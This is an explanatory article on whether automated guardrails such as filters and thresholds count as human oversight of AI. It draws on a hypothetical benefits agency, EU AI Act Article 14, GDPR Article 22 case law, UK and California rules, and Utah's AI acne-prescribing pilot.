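# When automated guardrails are counted as human oversight of AI

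## Human oversight, automated guardrails and the terms of the dispute

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and are prepared and able to intervene to reduce its risks. An automated guardrail is a software check, such as a filter, a limit or a threshold, that blocks, changes or refers an AI system's output without a person acting at that moment. Many organisations use both on the same system. People disagree about whether a guardrail can count as human oversight, given that a person wrote its rules in advance.

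In a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system recommends paying or refusing each of 10,000 applications. Of these recommendations, 1,000 are wrong, meaning that a careful official with the full file would have decided differently. Nobody at the agency knows which ones they are. A filter stops some recommendations, such as those that would pay more than the legal maximum. A caseworker sees the rest on a screen and signs them, and the decision letters in these cases cannot go out until she does.

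Human oversight here could mean the caseworker's review or the rule the manager wrote for the filter. The caseworker handles every case the filter lets through, but she may not examine any of them closely. The manager has never seen an application, but the rule stops some errors every day. If the caseworker signs whatever appears on her screen, every wrong recommendation that gets past the filter becomes a wrong decision.

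### Scores, thresholds and guardrails

The agency's system gives each case an algorithmic score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how likely the applicant is to qualify. A threshold turns the score into a recommendation to pay at 60 or above and refuse below 60. Somebody chose that threshold for all applicants at once. Two applicants with scores of 59 and 61 get opposite recommendations, although the system rates them almost alike. If the agency raises the threshold to 70, it will usually pay fewer people who do not qualify and refuse more people who do. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation, whether or not the reviewer turns out to be right.

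A guardrail can block an output, change it (for example, by cutting a payment down to the legal maximum), or refer it to a person and hold it until that person acts. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal duties into AI agents (systems that pursue goals by using software tools), uses the same three responses. Commercial products offer similar checks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes guardrails that block disallowed requests and others that validate or redact the final output. OpenAI supplies only the framework, and developers write the rules.

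Of the three, only referral involves a person in the individual case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, gives an example very close to the imagined agency in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system that checks eligibility for welfare should flag unclear cases to a human operator, such as those where income records conflict with the income an applicant declared. The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will do this automatically, because a system may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

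Guardrails also differ in how they recognise a problem. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote, such as "block any payment above the legal maximum", and it gives the same result every time. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on controlling the actions of AI agents, describes such rules as still the most widely deployed defence for consequential software actions, and notes that each is triggered by a surface pattern. Anyone who can read the rule can work out what it will do. Fixed rules can also make decisions by themselves, since automated decision-making does not need AI, as the EDPS points out. A rule that refuses every application with a missing document is a check on the AI system, but it also decides the outcome for the applicant.

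A learned classifier is a model trained on examples. It scores each output, for instance on how likely it is to be harmful, and a threshold determines whether the output passes. Google's cloud platform, one of the services that *Beyond Training* covers, offers filters for four categories of harm, with a choice of five blocking thresholds. The customer picks the threshold, but nobody wrote down the pattern the classifier responds to. Such a guardrail is a second AI system that checks the first and makes errors of its own. The argument that people control the outcome because they wrote the rules is therefore weaker for a classifier than for a fixed rule.

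Some designs combine several methods. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a software layer for running AI agents, first applies fixed rules and then compares the agent's intended action with a list of known bad actions. On a measure of word overlap, a score of 8 blocks the action and a score of 5 produces a warning. The system can also let the action pass, require evidence from the agent, or hold the action until a person approves it. Its settings also specify which kinds of action need a person. In the profile for coding work, an agent may never start a financial transaction, and it may change code in live use only after approval. Later safety checks can raise the level of human involvement but cannot lower it. Preset scores and categories therefore determine whether a person sees a given action.

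### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for human oversight are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and people use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "in the loop" can describe both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Under the causal test they propose, a person is in the loop (a gate, in their image) if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop (a switch) if the system decides by default and the person can step in to prevent, modify or override the result.

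The agency's caseworker is a gate, because no letter leaves without her signature. If letters instead went out after 48 hours unless she objected, she would be a switch, even though she would be looking at the same screen. Baum and Laux find the same change in role in a well-known scale of automation levels. On that scale, the move from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a limited time to veto" is one more step towards automation, but they see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

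The test does not measure how carefully anyone works, so a compulsory signature puts the caseworker in the loop even if she never opens a file. The result also depends on which process is being tested. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver intervenes, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes, a switch for the route, and neither for emergency braking. At the agency, the caseworker is a gate for the cases that the filter passes to her. If the filter refuses the rest without referring them to her, she has no part in those outcomes.

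People on the loop can intervene at three times. During operation (Baum and Laux call this synchronous), a person watches the system and can stop a decision before it takes effect. This includes a supervisor who reviews an overnight batch in the morning, before the agency releases it. Afterwards (asynchronous), a person reads logs or conducts a weekly audit and then adjusts the system, which affects only later cases. In advance (anticipatory), a person sets the limits within which the system may act. Only someone who intervenes during operation can change an individual decision, while the other two roles act on the process that produces the decisions.

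The manager who wrote the agency's filter rule fits the anticipatory role provided that, as Baum and Laux require, people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits in response. They class a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. If the rule became a fixed part of the software that nobody could amend, it would be a feature of the product and no longer a form of human involvement.

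Baum and Laux require more of a human overseer than being on the loop. The person must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI system creates. A caseworker who rubber-stamps recommendations, approving them without examining them, is therefore in the loop but not an overseer. A supervisor may well qualify even if they handle only one case in a hundred. One person can be both in the loop and an overseer, though Baum and Laux warn that someone who must act for the process to run may lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

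This definition leaves open whether a person who sets a guardrail's limits in advance is an overseer. The answer depends partly on the meaning of "consciously monitor". A manager who studies the filter's results every week and tightens the rule has a fair claim to be monitoring, while one who wrote the rule once has very little claim. "Substantially" is also hard to apply because, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, there is no established standard for "safe enough".

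The EDPS is less willing to count rules set in advance as human oversight. Its definition requires the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It accepts that oversight can also happen before a system goes into use, but it treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before the output takes effect. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only when the human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A filter running alone would not meet the definition of human oversight because it has no operator, though the EDPS also recommends guardrails. Its document offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what the law requires.

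### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) includes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits among the high-risk uses. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so adding a caseworker would not take the agency's system out of the category. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the agency).

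The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended in 2026. In plain words, its first four paragraphs provide as follows:

- **Paragraph 1.** The design of a high-risk system, including its interface, must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use.
- **Paragraph 2.** The purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that one could reasonably foresee. It matters most for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work.
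- **Paragraph 3.** The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
- **Paragraph 4.** The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able, in any particular situation, to set the output aside, override it or reverse it, and to bring the whole system to a safe halt. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

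Paragraph 4 of Article 14 concerns what people are able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under the Act, states that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Where the legislators wanted human confirmation before action, they required it explicitly. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No comparable rule applies to benefits.

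Article 14 does not mention guardrails. Paragraph 3 leaves room for them by allowing providers to build oversight measures into the system. Paragraph 4 weighs against counting them as human oversight, because it concerns natural persons who can reverse an output in a particular situation. A recital in the 2026 amendment lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among technical measures and other safeguards, but it is weak evidence about Article 14 because it explains a different article, on a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

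None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that installs its system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it without meeting Article 14 for more than two years after the duty begins for new systems.

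The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. One of the unfinished standards, the draft prEN 18229-1, is meant to put the Act's articles on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Commission has also promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but these will not settle what the Act means. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge. An agency that counts its filter as human oversight today is therefore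 relying on its own reading of the Act.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the issue is whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux read this wording as requiring that decisions pass through a person, which a caseworker who rubber-stamps them could formally satisfy, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people who can oversee the system effectively.

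### Three views of what counts

Some researchers, including Baum, Kiener and colleagues in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), hold that people exercise oversight when they set a system's limits in advance and keep revising them. Guardrails would then count as part of that oversight. Others hold that oversight requires a person who can change the individual decision, however good the filter is. A third view is that the agency may count a check as oversight only if it can show that the check works, whether the check is a filter or a caseworker.

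## The case for counting guardrails as human oversight

Supporters argue that a person can oversee a system through a filter by deciding what the system may not do and changing that decision when the results are bad. On this view, the manager who capped payments at the legal maximum oversees all 10,000 of the agency's applications without opening any of them.

### The wording of the AI Act

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, Article 14(3) provides that oversight measures "shall be ensured through either one or both" of two types: those the provider builds in and those it specifies for the deployer. "Either one" suggests that built-in measures can be enough. A filter that blocks payments above the legal maximum is a built-in measure, so a provider that installs it could say it has ensured human oversight.

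The Act's recitals also support counting guardrails as human oversight, though recitals only explain the articles and impose no duties of their own. Recital 73 says that human oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is close to a definition of a guardrail. Recital 73 explains Article 14 directly, unlike the 2026 recital that mentions "runtime prompt guardrails".

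The reply to this argument rests on the paragraphs before and after Article 14(3). Article 14(1) gives the task of oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Article 14(4) lists what those people must be able to do and ties that list to paragraphs 1, 2 and 3. A built-in measure under paragraph 3 therefore has to help someone do the things listed in paragraph 4, as a stop button does, or a screen that shows the caseworker why an applicant scored 59. On this reading, "either one or both" refers to whether the provider or the deployer puts the measures in place, and a person is needed in both cases. Recital 73 likewise calls for more than constraints, which are all that a filter running alone supplies. The same sentence also calls for a system that responds to its human operator and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

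The reply is the better reading of the text, but it still leaves guardrails a large role. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer, argues in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that machines may assist a human overseer but cannot replace that person's awareness of what the system is doing. He also considers how closely the person must follow individual decisions. The loosest arrangement he discusses is "human in command", a term from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, in which a person controls the system as a whole without following individual cases. If the system decided on pay rises, this person would check only that the overall results stayed within a set level of parity. Wojdyło does not rule out that this could satisfy Article 14(4)(e), which covers intervening in the system or stopping it, because the aim there may be to correct the system for the future. A manager who studies the filter's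 weekly figures and can halt the system is in much the same position.

Article 14(4)(d), on setting aside or reversing an output in a particular situation, is harder to satisfy when no person reviews each output. Wojdyło thinks the review needed depends on whether the output can be undone. He imagines an AI system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so he thinks a person must examine each removal before it happens. Where an output can be reversed, he would accept a later review of only some cases, such as those people challenge, and he recommends periodic tests of other results.

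Most of the agency's refusals would probably count as reversible if applicants can appeal and receive back payments, although these remedies might not undo the harm to a family evicted in the meantime. On this fairly permissive reading, the filter could run without a caseworker monitoring it, but somebody would still need the power to reopen a case.

There seem to be two other ways to avoid the requirement. The abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and no article expressly requires deployers to keep a system under human oversight. Wojdyło advises against relying on either. He accepts that the intensity of oversight can vary with the risk, but he thinks a provider whose system is too fast to oversee should change it, even if that makes it somewhat slower. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures.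 He offers this as one possible interpretation.

A more modest proposal is to have software do only part of the oversight. In a European Commission forum discussion that Phiri (2026) opened with *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, the commenter Remy Wehrung suggested that automated monitors could record the context of each decision and check that a person could still intervene, so not every oversight activity would need a human. Another commenter, Mototsugu Shiraki, agreed that such monitors will become more important but noted that they cannot supply a reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. Forum comments carry no legal weight, but Wehrung's proposal is easier to reconcile with Article 14 than the claim that a filter is enough, because it keeps a person who can intervene.

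### Speed, volume and limits set in advance

Some systems, such as emergency braking in a self-driving car, act too fast for anyone to correct them. Baum and Laux point out that people can still adjust the braking settings, such as the sensitivity or the distance at which braking starts, perhaps within a range fixed by law. They expect a similar difficulty with AI agents. Agents may act too fast, too opaquely and at too large a scale for people to monitor and correct them, but limits set in advance could still work.

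Even when decisions come slowly enough for a person to review, there may be too many of them. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each of the agency's 10,000 applications, the work takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year for one official. At one minute each it takes about 170 hours, but that is hardly enough time to read a file. Watching a system that mostly runs by itself is also tiring, because the monitor has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing the task. Baum and Laux draw here on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it.

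The argument from speed is strong in the examples where delay causes the harm and much weaker in those where delay only costs money. A car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for a person's approval, but a decision letter can, and so can many actions by software agents. ElephantBroker, for instance, holds certain actions until a person approves them. The agency could review every case properly if it hired more staff.

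Where people cannot usefully review each decision, they can exercise what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. Someone who reviews decisions, during operation or afterwards, asks whether a given decision was acceptable. Someone who sets limits asks whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Any choice by a software designer also narrows that range, so Baum and Laux set three conditions to separate anticipatory control from ordinary design:

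- **Timing.** The person acts on a live decision process, within the period in which the provider has the system in operation.
- **Target.** The limits are for a specific deployment, such as one agency's benefit decisions, and not for the system's behaviour in general.
- **Revision.** The limits stay open to change in the light of how the system behaves. Baum and Laux consider this condition the most crucial.

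A limit set in advance can still meet the condition on timing because the provider's operating period contains many rounds of work by the deployer. The agency configures the system, runs it on a batch of applications, inspects the results and configures it again. A limit that the manager sets on Monday comes before that week's decisions but long after the system went into service. The manager meets all three conditions by setting the cap for this agency and revisiting it after each batch, whereas a software company that ships the same default cap to every customer is designing a product rather than overseeing its use.

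A manager who meets the conditions counts as a human overseer only if they also meet Baum and Laux's separate definition, which requires conscious monitoring and a substantial reduction of risk. Baum and Laux say that a person who sets limits in advance is not monitoring while the deployer's system runs. But they also say that an overseer need not be involved in every decision, and the condition on revision already requires that someone can inspect the results. A manager who inspects them after each batch may therefore qualify, given evidence that the risks fall. The definition applies only to humans, so even on a generous reading, the manager is the overseer and the filter is a tool.

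Europe's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, also addresses cases in which nobody can step in. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August 2026. The public contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The contents also list three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Limits set in advance are not a separate category. Another clause covers the functions that let a designated person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state, which matches the abilities in Article 14(4). The headings alone do not settle whether a guardrail may stand in for a person when real-time intervention is infeasible.

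The draft is one of the standards still unfinished. Its public consultation closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The remaining steps could be quick, because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive consultation and leaves comments for the next version. Publication alone would not give the standard its main legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act and then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Only then can a provider that follows the standard benefit from a presumption that its system complies. The standard would affect the agency mostly through its supplier, since BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page says it is intended primarily for organisations that place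 AI systems on the market or put them into service.

### Consistency

A fixed rule also applies one human judgement to every case. Suppose that 100 of the agency's 1,000 wrong recommendations would pay more than the legal maximum. The filter stops all 100. A caseworker who notices nine in ten stops 90, and may notice fewer when she is tired. The filter also treats applicants in the same position alike, whoever is on duty. Supporters can fairly say that the filter carries out the manager's decision more faithfully than caseworkers would.

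This argument, too, is weaker for learned classifiers than for fixed rules. It also applies only to errors that somebody foresaw and could describe. The filter does not catch the other 900 wrong recommendations, some of which a caseworker might question.

Consistency also spreads mistakes. If the legal maximum rises in January and nobody updates the filter, it will block every correct payment between the old limit and the new one. A caseworker who misses the change gets only her own cases wrong, and a colleague may correct her. But an error in a rule is easier to fix once someone finds it, since a single amendment fixes it for all later applicants. To find it, someone has to check what the filter has blocked, which is why Baum and Laux emphasize revision so strongly.

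### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A one-year pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines fixed limits with human review that shrinks over time. An app from the company Nolla Health issues initial acne prescriptions to adults who have not visited a doctor, with guardrails that limit what the AI can prescribe and whom it can treat. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app offers only topical treatments, and the company says the system cannot improvise. It chooses from preapproved treatment pathways using facial images and structured clinical data. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app also gives each patient an acne severity score and that patients with severe or complex acne are to see a human doctor.

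Physicians review the prescriptions in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does | Role in Baum and Laux's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | In the loop |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | On the loop, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample weekly | On the loop, afterwards, for some cases only |

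The patient numbers come from ASCO AI in Oncology, while Sunil counts prescriptions. Bruce (2026) describes the whole arrangement as "physician oversight" in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for the hospital-news outlet Becker's. The phrase covers both a physician who can refuse a prescription and one who reads a sample up to a week later. From the second stage on, no physician approves a prescription before it goes out, so the arrangement relies more on the treatment list and the referral rule.

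This is easier to defend than it would be for heart medication because the stakes are lower. The app excludes oral drugs and severe acne, and a patient can stop using a cream. The pilot also comes close to Baum and Laux's conditions for anticipatory control. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers one product for twelve months and binds the company to the safeguards and oversight methods in its proposal. The company and the state can amend the proposal during the pilot if all parties sign.

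The agreement also makes Nolla Health answerable for the limits. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not exclude its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's outputs. The state grants relief from certain rules but expressly does not endorse the product.

The pilot's oversight is weaker on independence, because the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, as ASCO AI in Oncology notes. When an overseer is this close to the process, Baum and Laux suggest adding a structurally independent one at another level, for example to examine patterns across many decisions or check compliance with the law. Utah has some means of doing this, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement allows the company to share data with the state and with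 outside auditors the office has vetted.

Neither guardrail catches every kind of error. The treatment list keeps out dangerous drugs, but the AI can still choose the wrong cream from it. If the severity score decides who goes to a doctor, a severe case that the AI scores as moderate will not be referred, because the guardrail relies on the judgement it is supposed to check. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with fewer than 20 of the 500 in the second stage. The figure is the company's own, and agreement does not prove that a treatment was right.

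The pilot also leaves legal questions open. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration review, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all or only licensed physicians may.

If the benefits agency copied Utah's third stage, it might let the system decide all 10,000 applications and have a caseworker review a random 500 afterwards. She would find about 50 of the 1,000 wrong decisions if she recognised every one she saw. If 30 of those involved applicants with irregular incomes, the manager could write a rule referring all such applicants to a caseworker. Later applicants would benefit from a limit based on evidence, as supporters of anticipatory oversight hope. The other 950 or so wrong decisions would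 already have taken effect, and each would stand unless the applicant challenged it or somebody rechecked it.

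## The case for requiring a person who can change the decision

Weekly samples and better rules would help the agency's later applicants, but not someone whose wrongful refusal was among the roughly 950 errors the caseworker never saw. People who hold the second view of oversight argue that this applicant needed a person who could have changed the decision in their case. Data protection law has detailed tests of whether such a person exists, because some of its rules apply only when nobody took a real part in the decision.

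### Article 22 of the GDPR

The principle is older than the GDPR. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended the principle beyond the courts in 1995, and Article 22 of the GDPR has continued it since 2018.

Article 22 covers a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. The agency's refusals are therefore serious enough for Article 22, so the remaining question is whether they are "solely" automated.

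Article 22 makes a human decision the default, but it allows solely automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. In the cases of contract and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore allow the agency to decide all 10,000 applications by machine.

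Baum and Laux think a caseworker who rubber-stamps recommendations could formally satisfy the wording of Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities read it more strictly. The Article 29 Working Party, their joint body at the time, advised in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful. A decision still falls under Article 22 if someone approves every score without examining it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised similar advice from the UK regulator, that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

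The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, not merely as a right that people must invoke. On that reading, the agency has to arrange proper review before anyone complains. This protects applicants who do not know the rule exists. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, almost 40% of residents did not know they had a right to a person's involvement when a computer system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

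### The SCHUFA judgment

A reviewer may have full authority to override a score and still follow it almost every time. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and that the bank made the decision.

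The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought credit bureaus, as well as lenders, within Article 22.

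The agency runs its own scoring system, unlike a bank that buys scores from a bureau. But a court could reason in much the same way about a caseworker who refuses nearly everyone with a score below 60, because the score would have decided the outcome before she signed.

The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a low override rate does not prove strong reliance. Once the filter has stopped the 100 payments above the legal maximum, the caseworker sees 9,900 recommendations, of which 900 are wrong. A reviewer who made no mistakes would override all 900, or about 9% of the recommendations. If the caseworker overrides only 20, she has corrected at most 20 of the 900 errors. But a careful reviewer might also override only 20 if the system were far more accurate. A court would therefore have to look at how the caseworker reviews each file as well as how often she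 disagrees.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to show what its reviewers did.

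In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The French regulator CNIL had received the original complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers adequately.

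Uber has appealed, so the decision is not final. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That may well be true now, since the Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations, but it would not rebut the finding, which covers 2018 to 2022.

The decision is a problem for the view that guardrails count as human oversight. Someone at Uber presumably chose the rating below which the software acted, and may have revised it over the years, but the authority still found that no human had taken part. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, its deputy chair, in a statement quoted by PPC Land. In draft guidance of March 2025, the authority had already argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule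 an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal states that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have taken the decision. Member states seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March 2026 that a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a final text.

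### The UK's draft guidance

The UK has kept the test of human involvement but changed its consequences. In February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide those safeguards, but the limits are tighter where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

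The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it reads those words in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), addresses the argument that people oversee a system by building it. The ICO says that "merely designing or building" a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before anyone decides about a real person and so cannot alter a specific outcome. Typing in the data for the system to process does not count either.

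For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to do or have five things:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects people to apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. If these criteria applied in Utah, only the first 100 prescriptions in the acne pilot could meet them, because physicians see later ones after the system has issued them.

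The manager who revises the agency's payment cap after each batch fails the test for each applicant, because they see the results after the letters have gone out and never consider the individual case. The ICO's objection to designers, that they act long before any real decision, applies less to this manager, who does more than design a system. Anticipatory oversight may improve the system as a whole, but under the draft it does not count as meaningful human involvement in a decision.

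A caseworker could meet this requirement by doing fairly ordinary work. In the ICO's example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. By contrast, the ICO classes as solely automated a social security system that uses profiling to evaluate who is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay them.

#### Simple rules that a person has set

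One part of the draft helps the case for guardrails. The ICO does not treat every automated outcome as a decision by the system, because a decision needs some evaluation or analysis of personal information. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its software then accepts or rejects each card, the ICO says a human made the decision.

The agency's cap on payments resembles the card rule because it only compares a sum with a limit. Refusing applicants who score below 60 is just as simple a rule, but it differs from the card rule because the score evaluates the applicant. A rule that refuses every application with a missing document is harder to classify, because it involves no judgement about the person but can still deprive them of the benefit.

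If the missing-document rule counted as the manager's own decision, the refusal would fall outside the provisions on automated decisions, and the applicant would lose the safeguards they provide, even though no person had looked at the application. The payment card example works because little is at stake and the customer can use another card, so it is a weak basis for treating fixed rules in general as human decisions.

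#### Safeguards after the decision

The draft distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the special rules apply. Intervention is a safeguard for people who have already received a solely automated decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), they must be able to learn how the organisation reached the decision, give their side, obtain a human review and contest the result. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision. The organisation normally has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex.

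An organisation can avoid these duties by showing that a person was meaningfully involved from the start, which gives it a reason to overstate what its reviewers do. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, published on Inside Privacy by the law firm Covington, reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when, according to the ICO's evidence, the tools often made the decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, criticised the guidance for covering only the "extremely narrow area" of decisions with no meaningful human involvement. An applicant whose caseworker's involvement barely counts as meaningful could have fewer rights than one whose application no caseworker saw.

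The guidance is not final, and its passages on designers and simple rules could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the UK culture department's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission still calls its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. The finished text will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

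### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar test for businesses, and Rijo gives 1 January 2027 as the date from which the duties apply. Under the rules, a human is involved in a decision only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information
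- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A caseworker who sees only a score and a button would fail the second part, even if she had full authority and thought hard about every score, because she would have nothing to compare the score with. The rules do not bind public agencies, but a private lender whose loan officers used the same screen would face this problem.

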